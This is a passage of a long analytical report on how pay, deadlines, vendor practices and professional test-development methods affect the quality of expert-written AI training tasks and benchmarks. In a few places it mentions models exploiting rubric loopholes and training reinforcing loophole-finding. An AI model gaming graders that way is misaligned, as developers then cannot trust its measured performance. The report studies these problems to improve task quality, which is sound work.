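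A program can also get a lot of poor work when it recruits too fast. According to Futurism, *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program for training Google's models. The documents describe contributors submitting large amounts of gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. *AI Management* (2025), a blog post about the *Inc.* story, quotes a former contributor as saying that there was "no authentication at the beginning". It also quotes Scale AI's spokesperson, who called the story inaccurate and said that the company had safeguards to remove spam before delivery. Both accounts could be true, since contributors could have submitted spam that Scale AI removed before customers received the work.

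### Undisclosed AI use

Genuine experts may let a model do their work. A Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs (Tangermann, *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*). Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* allows experts to use models to correct grammar and lightly polish their wording, but not to judge responses or write explanations. It also says that people can generally tell human writing from a model's. That seems optimistic, particularly for short criteria or numerical answers, which leave little room for personal style.

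The model-failure requirement happens to filter out some answer keys copied from a model, because similar models will often give the same answer and pass the task, so the project rejects it. Copied keys get through when the tested models give different answers, and many of those keys will be wrong. Rubrics have no equivalent protection, because a model can write a plausible list of criteria and still fail to meet them all. A model-written rubric may therefore pass the difficulty test with the omissions described in the previous section.

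### Experts in the wrong subfield

An expert can be honest and well qualified but still be wrong for a task. Contrary Research gives the example of a physician who passes an assessment in diagnostic reasoning and doesn't have to requalify for each later project. This saves time, but the assessment may not show whether a cardiologist should write dermatology tasks. Some CritPt challenges went unaudited for lack of specialists, which suggests that an expert's specialty may need to match the task closely.

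Some mismatches between workers and tasks may be deliberate. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli accuses Scale AI of hiring en masse for its "expert" programs without proper vetting, and of mismatching workers with tasks to justify low pay. This is a critic's interpretation of leaked documents, and the motive is harder to establish than the mismatch.

People can sometimes do good work outside their profession. A feature in The Verge, quoted by Longreads, describes a chemist who found work demonstrating poker and singing for AI. If the chemist plays poker well, a chemistry degree is the wrong thing to check. A vendor could ask experts which topics they feel comfortable reviewing without looking anything up, then test them on those topics.

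### Contractors or full-time specialists?

Erdil and colleagues, who sell training tasks, predicted in 2025 that developers would move from large groups of low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months building context. Despite their commercial interest, there is a good argument for this change, because an author who sees how models exploit one rubric can close the same loophole in the next, and a permanent employee can learn what the developer is trying to achieve. Katya, the former journalist whose Mercor project stopped after two days, had no chance to learn either of these things.

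Suppose that 20% of an author's first 20 tasks are flawed, and that feedback reduces the rate to 5% for later tasks. A hundred contractors writing ten tasks each would then produce 200 flawed tasks out of 1,000, while ten full-time specialists writing 100 each would produce 80. This benefit depends on the feedback, since a full-time author who isn't told what they got wrong may repeat the same mistakes more often.

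Contractors have an advantage over full-time specialists when a project needs many kinds of knowledge. Mercor's APEX-Agents, for example, averaged fewer than two tasks per expert. No developer could keep a full-time specialist busy in every narrow area of law or medicine. Experts who write tasks full-time also gradually lose touch with current practice, so contractors who still see clients or patients are more likely to know which advice is outdated.

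Using many authors also keeps one person's misconception from dominating a subject. If a single specialist writes all 100 tasks on liability clauses and misunderstands one rule, every task that involves the rule may reward the same error. With ten authors, the other nine will probably apply the rule correctly, and reviewers may notice the inconsistency.

For most projects, it probably makes sense to use both full-time staff and contractors. Full-time staff can maintain the environments, edit rubrics and keep track of loopholes, since those skills carry over from one task to the next. Contractors can supply the specialist knowledge and check that the edits haven't changed the meaning. A lawyer who writes only three tasks may never become good at writing rubrics, but an experienced editor can ask the lawyer which state's law applies.

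## How do pay and deadlines affect rigor?

Paying experts per accepted task rewards rushing unless reviewers reject most rushed drafts, and a time limit on hourly work has much the same effect. Experiments on factory workers and online crowd workers partly support this. No published study seems to measure how pay or deadlines affect how often expert-written training tasks are flawed. The press accounts below mostly concern private training projects, while GPQA, the clearest example of paying writers for quality, is a benchmark.

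### What each pay scheme rewards

Suppose a lawyer can write a contract task carefully in six hours or hastily in two, and reviewers accept 95% of the careful drafts and 70% of the hasty ones. The table shows what the lawyer earns per hour under five pay schemes.

| Scheme | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| $60 an hour | $60 | $60 |
| $60 an hour, for at most three hours per task | $30 | $60 |
| $200 per accepted task | $32 | $70 |
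| $200 per accepted task, plus $200 if a second expert reaches the same answer | $60 | $112 |
| A chance of a $5,000 prize | $17 | $5 |

The figures are invented. In the fourth row, the second expert is assumed to agree with 90% of the careful tasks and 60% of the hasty ones. In the last row, a careful task is assumed to have a 2% chance of winning and a hasty one a 0.2% chance.

Plain hourly pay gives the lawyer no reason to hurry, but also no reason to finish, so a vendor that pays by the hour will want to monitor the time spent. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions specialist rates of $150 an hour and beyond, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) says that some professionals earn hundreds of dollars an hour. A time cap turns the hourly rate into a flat fee for anyone who reaches it, so the lawyer gets $180 whether the draft takes three hours or six.

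Prizes are the only scheme in the table that pays more for careful work, because an average task wins nothing. But they reward whatever the judges look for. HLE also offered prizes, and its reviewers mainly scored difficulty and interest.

### Why a fee per task favors haste

Average hourly pay on a flat fee is the fee times the acceptance rate, divided by the hours worked. At $200 per task, a careful draft that takes six hours and is accepted 95% of the time earns about $32 an hour, while a hasty one that takes two hours and is accepted 70% of the time earns $70. Careful work would pay better only if reviewers accepted fewer than about 32% of the hasty drafts.

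The size of the fee doesn't matter. Care pays better only if

$$\frac{\text{acceptance rate of hasty drafts}}{\text{acceptance rate of careful drafts}} < \frac{\text{hours for a hasty draft}}{\text{hours for a careful draft}}$$

The right side is one-third here, and doubling the fee doubles both returns. The bonus in the fourth row fails for the same reason. A hasty draft earns it about half as often as a careful one but takes the lawyer only a third of the time.

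The incentive to rush depends on how much time it saves. If a hasty draft took four hours instead of two, it would pay $35 an hour, compared with $32 for a careful one, and a little professional pride could easily outweigh the difference.

Much of the harm from hasty work falls on the buyer, who pays $200 for an accepted task whether it was written carefully or hastily. If reviewers catch 70% of flawed drafts and never reject a sound one, the acceptance rates imply that 7% of careful drafts and 43% of hasty ones are flawed. That would leave flaws in 2% of accepted careful tasks and 18% of accepted hasty ones.

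A penalty could reverse the incentive, but it would have to be about $271 per rejected draft, and few experts would sign a contract with that term. The threat of losing future work can have the same effect. If the lawyer expects to earn another $5,000 from the project, a one-in-18 chance of dismissal after each rejection is an expected loss about equal to the penalty. The threat works only if the lawyer believes the project will last and managers dismiss people for flawed work rather than slow work.

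Requiring that current models fail the task makes the flat fee's incentives worse. In the earlier example, models fail 10% of sound drafts and 98% of drafts with a wrong answer key. Before any human review, a sound draft therefore earns its author $20 on average, and a wrongly keyed one earns $196. If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong keys, a wrongly keyed draft still earns $59 on average. Even if no one cheats, careless authors will earn more per draft than careful ones and have more reason to stay.

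### Paying for what can be counted

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general version of this problem. Earlier theory mostly treated a worker's effort as a single quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, let the worker divide attention between several activities, some of which the employer can't measure well. In a simple version for task writing, the author chooses how much effort *n* to put into producing tasks and how much effort *c* into checking them, to maximize

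$$w + bn - C(n, c)$$

Here *w* is a fixed wage, *b* is the payment for output and *C* is the author's cost of effort. Suppose that working harder at either output or checking makes the other more tiring. When *b* is zero, the author still does some of both, out of conscientiousness or to avoid boredom. Raising *b* increases output, *n*, which makes checking more tiring, so the author does less of it and *c* falls.

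Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can count output perfectly and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for other activities that compete with it for workers' attention. They think this helps explain why a magazine may pay a freelancer by the word but a staff writer a fixed wage. Their argument also gives developers a reason to employ some task authors full-time, besides the benefits of experience.

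A fixed wage doesn't help much if the author does almost no checking unless paid specifically for it. It is also less necessary if the vendor can measure flaws reliably, because the vendor can then pay for both quantity and quality.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the prediction on 126 workers who assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices in five Chinese factories. The workers could earn a bonus of about 40% of their base pay for quantity. They believed that nobody could trace a defect to them, but inspectors secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it. Hourly output rose by 26% and the defect rate by 61%.

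Nearly all of the increase in output and defects came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 50% and their defect rate by 97%, so they produced about three times as many defective units per hour. Workers who already earned piece rates raised their output by only 5%, and their defect rate didn't change significantly. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already close to their limits. The increase in defects might not matter much in a factory, because doubling a 1% defect rate still leaves 98% of the units sound. It matters more for a vendor whose flaw rate is already as high as those found in benchmarks.

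The secrecy also matters. Several earlier field experiments found that paying for quantity didn't harm quality, but in most of the earlier research workers knew that their employer could observe quality. A vendor knows who wrote each task, so task authors are less anonymous than the factory workers were. But if nobody audits accepted tasks, or if the developer finds a flaw and doesn't tell the vendor, authors can reasonably assume that their mistakes won't be traced to them.

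### Experiments with online workers

Most experiments on pay and quality in online work have used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs, often for well under a dollar. In experiments from 2009, Mason and Watts had workers sort traffic-camera pictures by time and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. Those who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. However, paying only for completed puzzles produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. By analogy, a vendor should probably pay for a complete rubric, because paying for each criterion would encourage padding.

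*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for good work on four kinds of job. Workers got 50 cents for doing the job, and those in the bonus groups could earn another dollar.

| Job | Workers | Needed for the bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 typing errors in an article | 1,000 | 75% of the errors that others found | 1.3 more errors found |
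| Say whether pairs of images are identical | 800 | 80% correct | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme |
| Transcribe handwriting | 220 | 90% of words correct | No significant change |
| Transcribe heavily accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No significant change |

Ho and colleagues suggest that bonuses help only when extra effort improves the result. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. In both transcription jobs, people who took longer did no better. The handwriting was easy enough that workers got 95% of the words right without a bonus. The speech was harder, and workers got 75% right, but listening again apparently didn't help people who couldn't understand the accent.

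If this carries over to experts, a bonus should reduce some kinds of flaws much more than others. Paying for accuracy should reduce arithmetic slips, because a physicist who solves a problem twice will catch more of them. An employment lawyer who never thinks to name the state in a prompt is more like the listener who can't make out the accent, because rereading the prompt won't help the lawyer notice the omission. In that case, paying a reviewer from another state would help more than a bonus.

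Ho and colleagues recommend a cheap pilot, in which the employer pays a fixed amount and plots time spent against quality. A vendor already records its experts' hours, so it would only need an independent audit of a sample of their tasks. The results would need careful interpretation, because difficult tasks take longer and are easier to get wrong.

The size of the bonus and the threshold for earning it also mattered. A five-cent bonus did almost nothing. Requiring people to find 25% of the errors that others had found worked about as well as requiring 75%, but requiring all of them was not significantly better than offering no bonus, perhaps because some people gave up. Experts might also give up if a vendor withholds a bonus over a single disputed criterion.

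Unlike Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues found that higher unconditional pay also improved proofreading, with workers finding 1.3 more errors. They attribute this to workers' fear of rejection, which is present even when nobody has mentioned a standard and matters more when there is more to lose. As that would predict, workers who were told that finding a single error would guarantee their base pay found fewer errors. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally was less efficient, though, with a total cost of $1.50 per worker compared with 97 cents when the dollar was conditional.

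*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports an experiment in which the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, but changing the bonus between two similar jobs affected both. That is a reason to worry about pay cuts in the middle of a project. In another experiment, Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers and paid workers on a difficult astronomy job and found that employers could use the pay scheme to trade quality for speed.

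These results are a weak guide to the size of any effect on experts. The jobs in the proofreading and image experiments took minutes rather than hours, and their correct answers were easy to establish. Doctors and lawyers also bring professional habits to their work, which experiments with a dollar bonus don't test.

### Paying authors when other experts agree

Most bonuses need a standard of quality, which is hard to find when a task's author may be the only person who has worked out the answer. One substitute is agreement among workers. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers under the two best schemes averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08. One scheme reduced workers'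 pay when they disagreed with others, and the other used a scoring rule designed to reward honest reports. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

GPQA, a 2023 benchmark by David Rein and colleagues, applied a similar idea to experts. People who had or were pursuing a PhD wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field attempted each question without seeing the writer's answer, and skilled people from other fields tried it with web access. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders answered wrongly. The first bonus alone might encourage easy questions, and the second alone might encourage wrong answer keys. Together, they favor questions that are hard for outsiders but that other experts can answer.

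The experts agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes they recognized in retrospect. The outsiders scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. Even with these bonuses, experts failed to confirm about a quarter of the keys. Not all of those keys were wrong, because a second expert can get a sound question wrong if it is outside their subfield.

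GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, has 198 questions, mainly ones that the experts answered correctly and most outsiders missed. Leading models have scored above 90% on it, so fewer than 10% of its answer keys are probably wrong, unless the models had memorized the published answers. That is much lower than the share of HLE questions that needed a new problem statement or answer, which was about a quarter. But the selection of questions may explain the difference more than the bonuses do, and GPQA had no comparison group of authors who weren't offered bonuses. Paying for agreement also can't catch a misconception that the author and the second expert share.

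### Time limits, pay cuts and sudden closures

Josh Dzieza (2026) gives the fullest account of working conditions in *你可能會是下個目標*, a repost of a feature for The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Nearly all said that projects required more, allowed less time and paid less as they went on. Katya, the former journalist, later joined a Mercor project almost identical to her first, except that she also had to make the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

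Mercor could deduct time that its tracking software classified as unproductive. Another worker, Chris, saw colleagues mention in the project chat that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task. The next day they were gone. He started turning the timer off while he read the instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over.

Unlogged, unpaid work may protect quality in the short run, because the task still gets the time it needs. But it makes the vendor's time records inaccurate. If a task takes five hours and the author logs three and a half, a target of three and a half hours looks realistic, and managers have no reason to relax it. Any analysis that uses these records to compare time spent with quality would also be wrong.

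Even hourly workers can have a reason to rush. On Katya's second project, rating chatbot conversations, managers announced new tasks in the chat, and people dropped what they were doing to work through them before they ran out. Anyone who spent twice as long on each task would probably get fewer of them. A vendor could avoid this race by reserving tasks for each person.

Workers also have little reason to put effort into a project that could end without warning. In November 2025, Mercor closed a Meta project in which about 5,000 people tagged videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do almost the same work for $16. Wilkins reports in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* that Mercor justified the lower rate with "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this kind of contract work can pause or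 end at any time as the client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job.

Most of this is evidence that workers face hardship, not that they write worse tasks. Some of it concerns people who tag videos rather than write tasks, and a parent who has to start work at 7 p.m. may still write an excellent rubric. The lawsuits that Dzieza describes accuse Mercor of misclassifying employees as independent contractors, which is a separate issue from whether their work is accurate. People with complaints may also be more willing to talk to a journalist, though Dzieza did speak to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

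One account connects a deadline to the content of a task. A retail expert was trying to write requests for analytics dashboards that models would fail, and her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked two chatbots how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. Vendors forbid this, and it undermines what the client is paying for. But she is one person, and nobody reported whether the resulting tasks were flawed.

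More direct complaints about quality appear in a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. It concerns people who rated answers from Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, not task authors. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words in that time, and she began to doubt her own ratings. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Google replied that the ratings are one of many data points for measuring its systems and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

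Vendors could measure how much deadlines affect rigor by randomly giving authors on the same project either three and a half or eight hours per task, then having independent experts audit the tasks without knowing which deadline applied. If the true flaw rates were 20% and 10%, about 200 tasks in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### Reviewers and vendors have quotas too

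Reviewers may also rush, even though their rejections are supposed to give authors a reason not to. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 per task, a full solution takes two hours and a skim takes 20 minutes. The reviewer then earns $30 an hour by solving the task and $180 an hour by skimming it. Approval is also the easiest verdict after a skim, since a rejection needs a reason and the author may dispute it. A bonus for every flaw found would create the opposite problem by giving reviewers a reason to object to trivial wording issues.

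Requiring two reviewers to agree doesn't necessarily help. One of the Google raters told Bansal that when raters disagreed, they held consensus meetings in which the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". Pressure to agree can hide disagreement that would have shown that a task was ambiguous.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest under weaker ones. For task writing, this is a reason to pay reviewers by the hour without a tight cap, even if authors earn a fee per task. It might even make sense to accept faster drafting and spend the savings on checking. In the $200 example, 18% of the accepted hasty tasks were flawed. A blind solve that caught 80% of those would cut the share to about 4%, not far above the 2% for careful drafts, although the second expert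 would also fail some sound tasks. However, a vendor might shorten the drafting time and keep the savings.

Several people in the industry described to Dzieza a pattern in which a developer orders chemistry tasks, pauses the project to test the first batch, and then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the vendor's quoted price is now too low, and the vendor either cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. For example, if the quote allowed five hours per task at $60 an hour and the new version takes seven, the author's pay for each task rises from $300 to $420. To keep it at $300, the vendor would have to cut the rate to about $43 an hour or insist on the old five-hour target.

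These contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many require a vendor to deliver a fixed number of tasks by a fixed date. Dzieza reports that vendors compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars from about half a dozen AI companies, and that managers became more anxious and threatening as deadlines approached. A vendor that had to deliver a fixed number of tasks would be in the same position as an author paid a flat fee, because the buyer can count the tasks on delivery but may not discover their flaws until training.

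A developer could reduce this pressure by agreeing to a new price and deadline whenever it changes the instructions, and by holding back part of the payment until it has audited a random sample of tasks. The sample should include tasks that the model passed, because otherwise the vendor will still have little reason to fix graders that accept bad work.

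## What can AI task writing learn from professional test development?

Professional test developers assume experts will miss some flawed questions, so they try each question on real candidates before it counts toward anyone's score. AI projects could copy most of the steps before that trial for a few hundred dollars a task, but the trial is much harder to reproduce. The evidence below comes from exams for people and from AI benchmarks, not from private training sets.

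### How a medical licensing question is made

Doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practice unsupervised. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the exam, teaches question writers with a manual, the *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021). One sample question in it describes a 32-year-old man who has been getting weaker for four days. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago, and he has lost his reflexes but not his sense of touch. Candidates choose the most likely diagnosis from five options, and the answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease.

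A medical licensing exam question starts with a blueprint, which lists the topics the exam must cover and how many questions each needs. Staff look for topics with too few questions and assign them to authors. According to *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009), new authors attend a multi-day workshop and then write about 50 questions a year at home. They receive a small honorarium and some continuing-education credit, so they can't earn much by rushing.

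The manual's rules keep the wording from confusing candidates who know the answer or helping those who don't. For example, a candidate should be able to answer with the options covered, and the correct option shouldn't be the longest. An editor checks the draft against the house style and returns it to the author, who confirms the answer key again.

The author then reads the question aloud to a committee, which accepts, rewrites or deletes it. Committees accept at least 90% of the questions they see. With about 40 committees, 300 members and 50 questions per member, each committee would review about 375 questions a year. If it met once a year for three days, it would spend about four minutes on each. HLE's reviewers had about as long per question, but committee members get the questions in advance, and a doctor can answer one in a minute or two.

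Accepted questions go into live exams unscored. At least 200 candidates answer each one without knowing that it doesn't count. A second committee then sees the results, but only for questions that 30% to 97% of candidates got right and that strong candidates got right more often than weak ones. It can approve a question, send it back for revision or another trial, or delete it. Approved questions come up for review again after three years, in case medicine has changed, and NBME eventually retires them. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes the same sequence today.

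Questions that fail the trial usually fail because of their statistics rather than faulty construction, according to *Why does the USMLE use experimental items?* (2020), a post on the medical-education blog The Sheriff of Sodium. Some of those are presumably too easy. The rest have problems that a trained author, an editor and a committee all missed.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Test developers call a question an item. Item difficulty is the share of candidates who get it right, so, confusingly, a higher number means an easier question. Item discrimination is the correlation between getting the item right and the total score. Some testers leave the item itself out of the total, which gives

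$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the item difficulty, *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average scores on the rest of the exam for candidates marked right and wrong on the item, and *s* is the standard deviation of those scores.

Suppose eight candidates answer the question about the weak man, and someone has entered myasthenia gravis, another cause of weakness, as the answer key.

| Score on the rest of the exam | Candidate's answer | Correct key | Wrong key |
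|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Guillain-Barré | right | wrong |
| 88 | Guillain-Barré | right | wrong |
| 81 | Guillain-Barré | right | wrong |
| 76 | Guillain-Barré | right | wrong |
| 70 | Myasthenia gravis | wrong | right |
| 64 | Guillain-Barré | right | wrong |
| 58 | Myasthenia gravis | wrong | right |
| 51 | Poliomyelitis | wrong | wrong |
| **Difficulty** | | 63% | 25% |
| **Discrimination** | | +0.74 | −0.36 |

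With the wrong key, the candidates who get credit average 64 on the rest of the exam and the others average 75, so even someone who knows no neurology can see that something is wrong.

Billings and colleagues give an example in which only 2% of students chose the keyed answer and the discrimination was −0.21. Another option was chosen by 76% of all students and 91% of the top quarter. They conclude that this option is almost certainly the right answer, but still want an expert to confirm it before anyone scores the question. In another example, 43% chose one option, 31% chose the keyed answer, and the discrimination was −0.09. They read this as a sign that the question has two correct answers.

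These statistics detect disagreement between the key and the strongest candidates. If those candidates share the author's misconception, the wrong key will look excellent.

Testing organizations treat a question that only 2% of candidates get right as possibly flawed, while many AI projects would pay for it. Even the minimum pass rate of 2 to 3% that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted is less than a tenth of the USMLE's minimum. A project that requires models to fail therefore loses one of the main signs testers use to spot flawed questions.

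In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) used that sign to check three statistics exams written for people. They gave the multiple-choice questions to 15 AI models and reviewed every question that no more than one model got right. Two of the 25 answer keys in a high-school exam were wrong. They found no errors among 40 questions in an introductory college test or eight in a graduate exam. With so few questions, these results are weak evidence about which exam had better writers. If two wrong keys were distributed at random among the 73 questions, both would be in the high-school exam about 11% of the time. The check would also have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

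### Do writing rules and training help?

The best-known evidence that the rules matter is Steven Downing's 2005 study of four exams for medical students. Three raters who hadn't seen the results judged that 36% to 65% of each exam's questions broke at least one standard rule. Scored on the sound questions alone, 53% of students would have passed, compared with 47% on the flawed ones. The flaws had little effect on the exams' reliability or other statistics, so a teacher who checked only those would have missed the problem.

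Marie Tarrant and James Ware (2008) found flaws in nearly half the questions in ten nursing exams. The flaws helped some borderline students pass, probably because badly written options gave away the answer, and lowered the marks of some of the strongest students. Because flaws can make a question easier or harder, a project that reviews only hard tasks will miss the ones that give away the answer.

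No one in either study rewrote the flawed questions and tested them again, so the differences could partly reflect the questions' subject matter. The same limitation applies to newer work that Moore and Diana (2026) review in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*. Across three sets of questions, people took 14 to 29% longer to answer those that software flagged for confusing wording. But in a set of 7,126 science and mathematics questions, automated flags explained only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty, and just 3% in mathematics.

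Training question writers seems to help a lot. Ralph Jozefowicz and colleagues (2002) had reviewers rate 555 questions from three medical schools on a five-point scale. Questions by writers whom NBME had trained averaged 4.24, and those by writers without formal training averaged 2.03. Some of the researchers worked for NBME, the reviewers were rating the qualities that NBME teaches, and teachers who seek out training may have been better writers already. Even if such causes explain half the gap, a course of a few days would still have raised ratings by more than a point.

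### AI benchmarks under exam-writing rules

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied the testers' rules to 12 multiple-choice AI benchmarks. Language models checked up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark against 19 rules that Tarrant and colleagues had used on nursing exams. The nursing research counts a question as unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, over 90% of questions broke at least two. HellaSwag had the worst result, with its questions breaking an average of 44% of the rules. In that benchmark, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and software wrote the wrong options.

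Benchmarks built from student exams had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowd workers or software. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, was the best of the others. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the exam-based sets cover school and university subjects, while most of the rest test common sense. Sentence-completion questions like HellaSwag's also break some writing rules by design.

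The judging models also made many mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of these models, was scored on a separate collection of university-level exam questions, and its scores imply that about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. If the same is true of the exam-based benchmarks, their true flaw rates are lower than reported and educators' advantage is larger.

The flaws affected the benchmarks' results. Ten AI models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved some models up or down two places in the ranking, a bigger change than removing the same number of questions at random produced. As with Downing's exams, the flawed questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

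Language models that tried to repair flawed questions often introduced new flaws. Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using a list of each question's flaws. The share that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original didn't. They saw the same problem in MMLU-Pro, a revision of an older benchmark for which language models wrote extra wrong options to make the questions harder. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the answer is "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

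Fixing a flawed question can also change what it tests. Moore and Diana describe a pilot in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revisions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested what the author intended. An author who accepts an AI edit should therefore answer the new version from scratch.

A question can follow all 19 rules and still have a wrong answer key, so the low flaw rates of exam-based benchmarks are evidence that the questions are well written, not that the answers are correct.

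### Where the comparison breaks down

Testing organizations get their trials almost free, because the candidates are taking the exam anyway. At a minute and a half per question, 200 candidates spend five hours in total on each new question. For the contract-review task, 200 lawyers working three hours each at $100 an hour would cost $60,000. A much smaller trial wouldn't give a usable discrimination figure, because the standard error of a correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people, or 0.07 for 200 candidates and 0.45 for five. With five lawyers, a vendor couldn't use this method to tell a good task from one with the wrong answer key. AI models can take the candidates' place, but this has complications, which a later section covers.

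The stand-ins also need to resemble the eventual test takers. The profession's main guidelines are *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations for education research, psychology and measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). The 1999 edition, excerpted in the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), asks for trial groups that are as representative as possible of the people who will take the test. For a training task, the test taker is the model the developer is about to train, which the vendor may not have access to. The model also changes during training, whereas next year's medical graduates will be much like this year's.

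Long, open-ended tasks also make it impractical to ask enough questions for a reliable score. Billings and colleagues recommend 100 or more, which would take each lawyer at least 300 hours at three hours per contract task. A vendor could instead treat each rubric criterion as an item and correlate it with the total, but that measures only whether the criterion agrees with the rest of the rubric. If most criteria reward mentioning something, longer memos score higher, and a criterion that deducts points for padding would have a negative discrimination. A vendor that followed the testers' rule would then delete the only criterion that discourages padding.

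Human candidates also exploit loose questions, which testers call testwiseness. Billings and colleagues show how someone who knows nothing about anesthetics can find the right answer by choosing the option whose words recur most across the choices. But a candidate normally sees a question once and never learns whether that guess earned a point, whereas training reinforces whatever behavior earns points. A trial before training shows how the model behaves before it has been rewarded for finding the loophole.

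Testers keep monitoring questions after the trial. If the share of candidates who get one right suddenly changes, they suspect that it has leaked, that the medicine in it is out of date or that schools have stopped teaching the topic. An AI developer can monitor pass rates in the same way, but successful training can also cause a sudden rise. Someone has to read the attempts to tell whether the rise comes from training or from a problem with the task.

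The most important difference is that exams are used to rank people or decide who passes, while training tasks are used to teach a model. One wrong answer in an exam's key loses a licensing candidate one mark out of hundreds, and the testers can drop the question and recalculate everyone's score. A developer who finds a wrong answer after training can delete the task, but the model has already learned from it. To undo that, the developer would have to retrain from an earlier version of the model. Checking before use is therefore more valuable for training tasks than for exams.

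Using tasks to teach a model also changes which ones are worth keeping. Discrimination near zero can mean that a question measures a different skill from the rest of the test. That is a reason to drop it from a test, but an AI developer may want the model to learn that skill. Even in education, Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, argue that methods built for ranking students are poorly suited to testing what students know. They want designers to write down every assumption from the start. They also object to the usual split between the people who write questions and those who analyze the results, which they compare to an assembly line.

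### What carries over, and what it would cost

That split is wider in AI training, where the author often doesn't know who the client is and the developer holds all the results. USMLE authors see how candidates did on trialled questions. A developer could send authors a few scored attempts at their own tasks. This would take little beyond the time to read them, and the main obstacle is secrecy.

The rule about covering the options also adapts well. A reviewer could read only the prompt, write down what a good answer must contain, and compare that list with the rubric or tests. Any graded requirement that the reviewer couldn't have known from the prompt is probably a flaw. This check would have exposed the unstated `get_annotation` requirement in SWE-bench Verified. Unlike a full blind solve, it doesn't require anyone to complete the task.

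NBME has also retired question formats that produced too many errors. It no longer uses true-false questions, in which candidates mark every correct option. Billings and colleagues explain that writers find these questions easy to produce, but reviewers often change the answer key. A vendor could track which kinds of rubric criteria its reviewers rewrite most often and stop accepting them.

The table gives rough costs per task, assuming $100 an hour for experts and $50 for editors. The times are guesses.

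| Practice | Short physics question | Contract task with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours of author training, spread over ten tasks | $20 | $20 |
| Editing, and the author's approval of the edits | $50 | $100 |
| A reviewer's list of requirements from the prompt alone | $17 | $50 |
| Discussion by four experts | $67 | $300 |
| One later review for outdated content | $17 | $50 |
| **Total** | **$171** | **$520** |
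| Trial on 200 people | $5,000 | $60,000 |

Everything except the trial would add about a quarter to the cost of a $2,000 contract task but nearly double the cost of a $200 physics question. For cheap tasks, a vendor might keep the editing and the prompt-only check, and hold the group discussion only for a sample of them.

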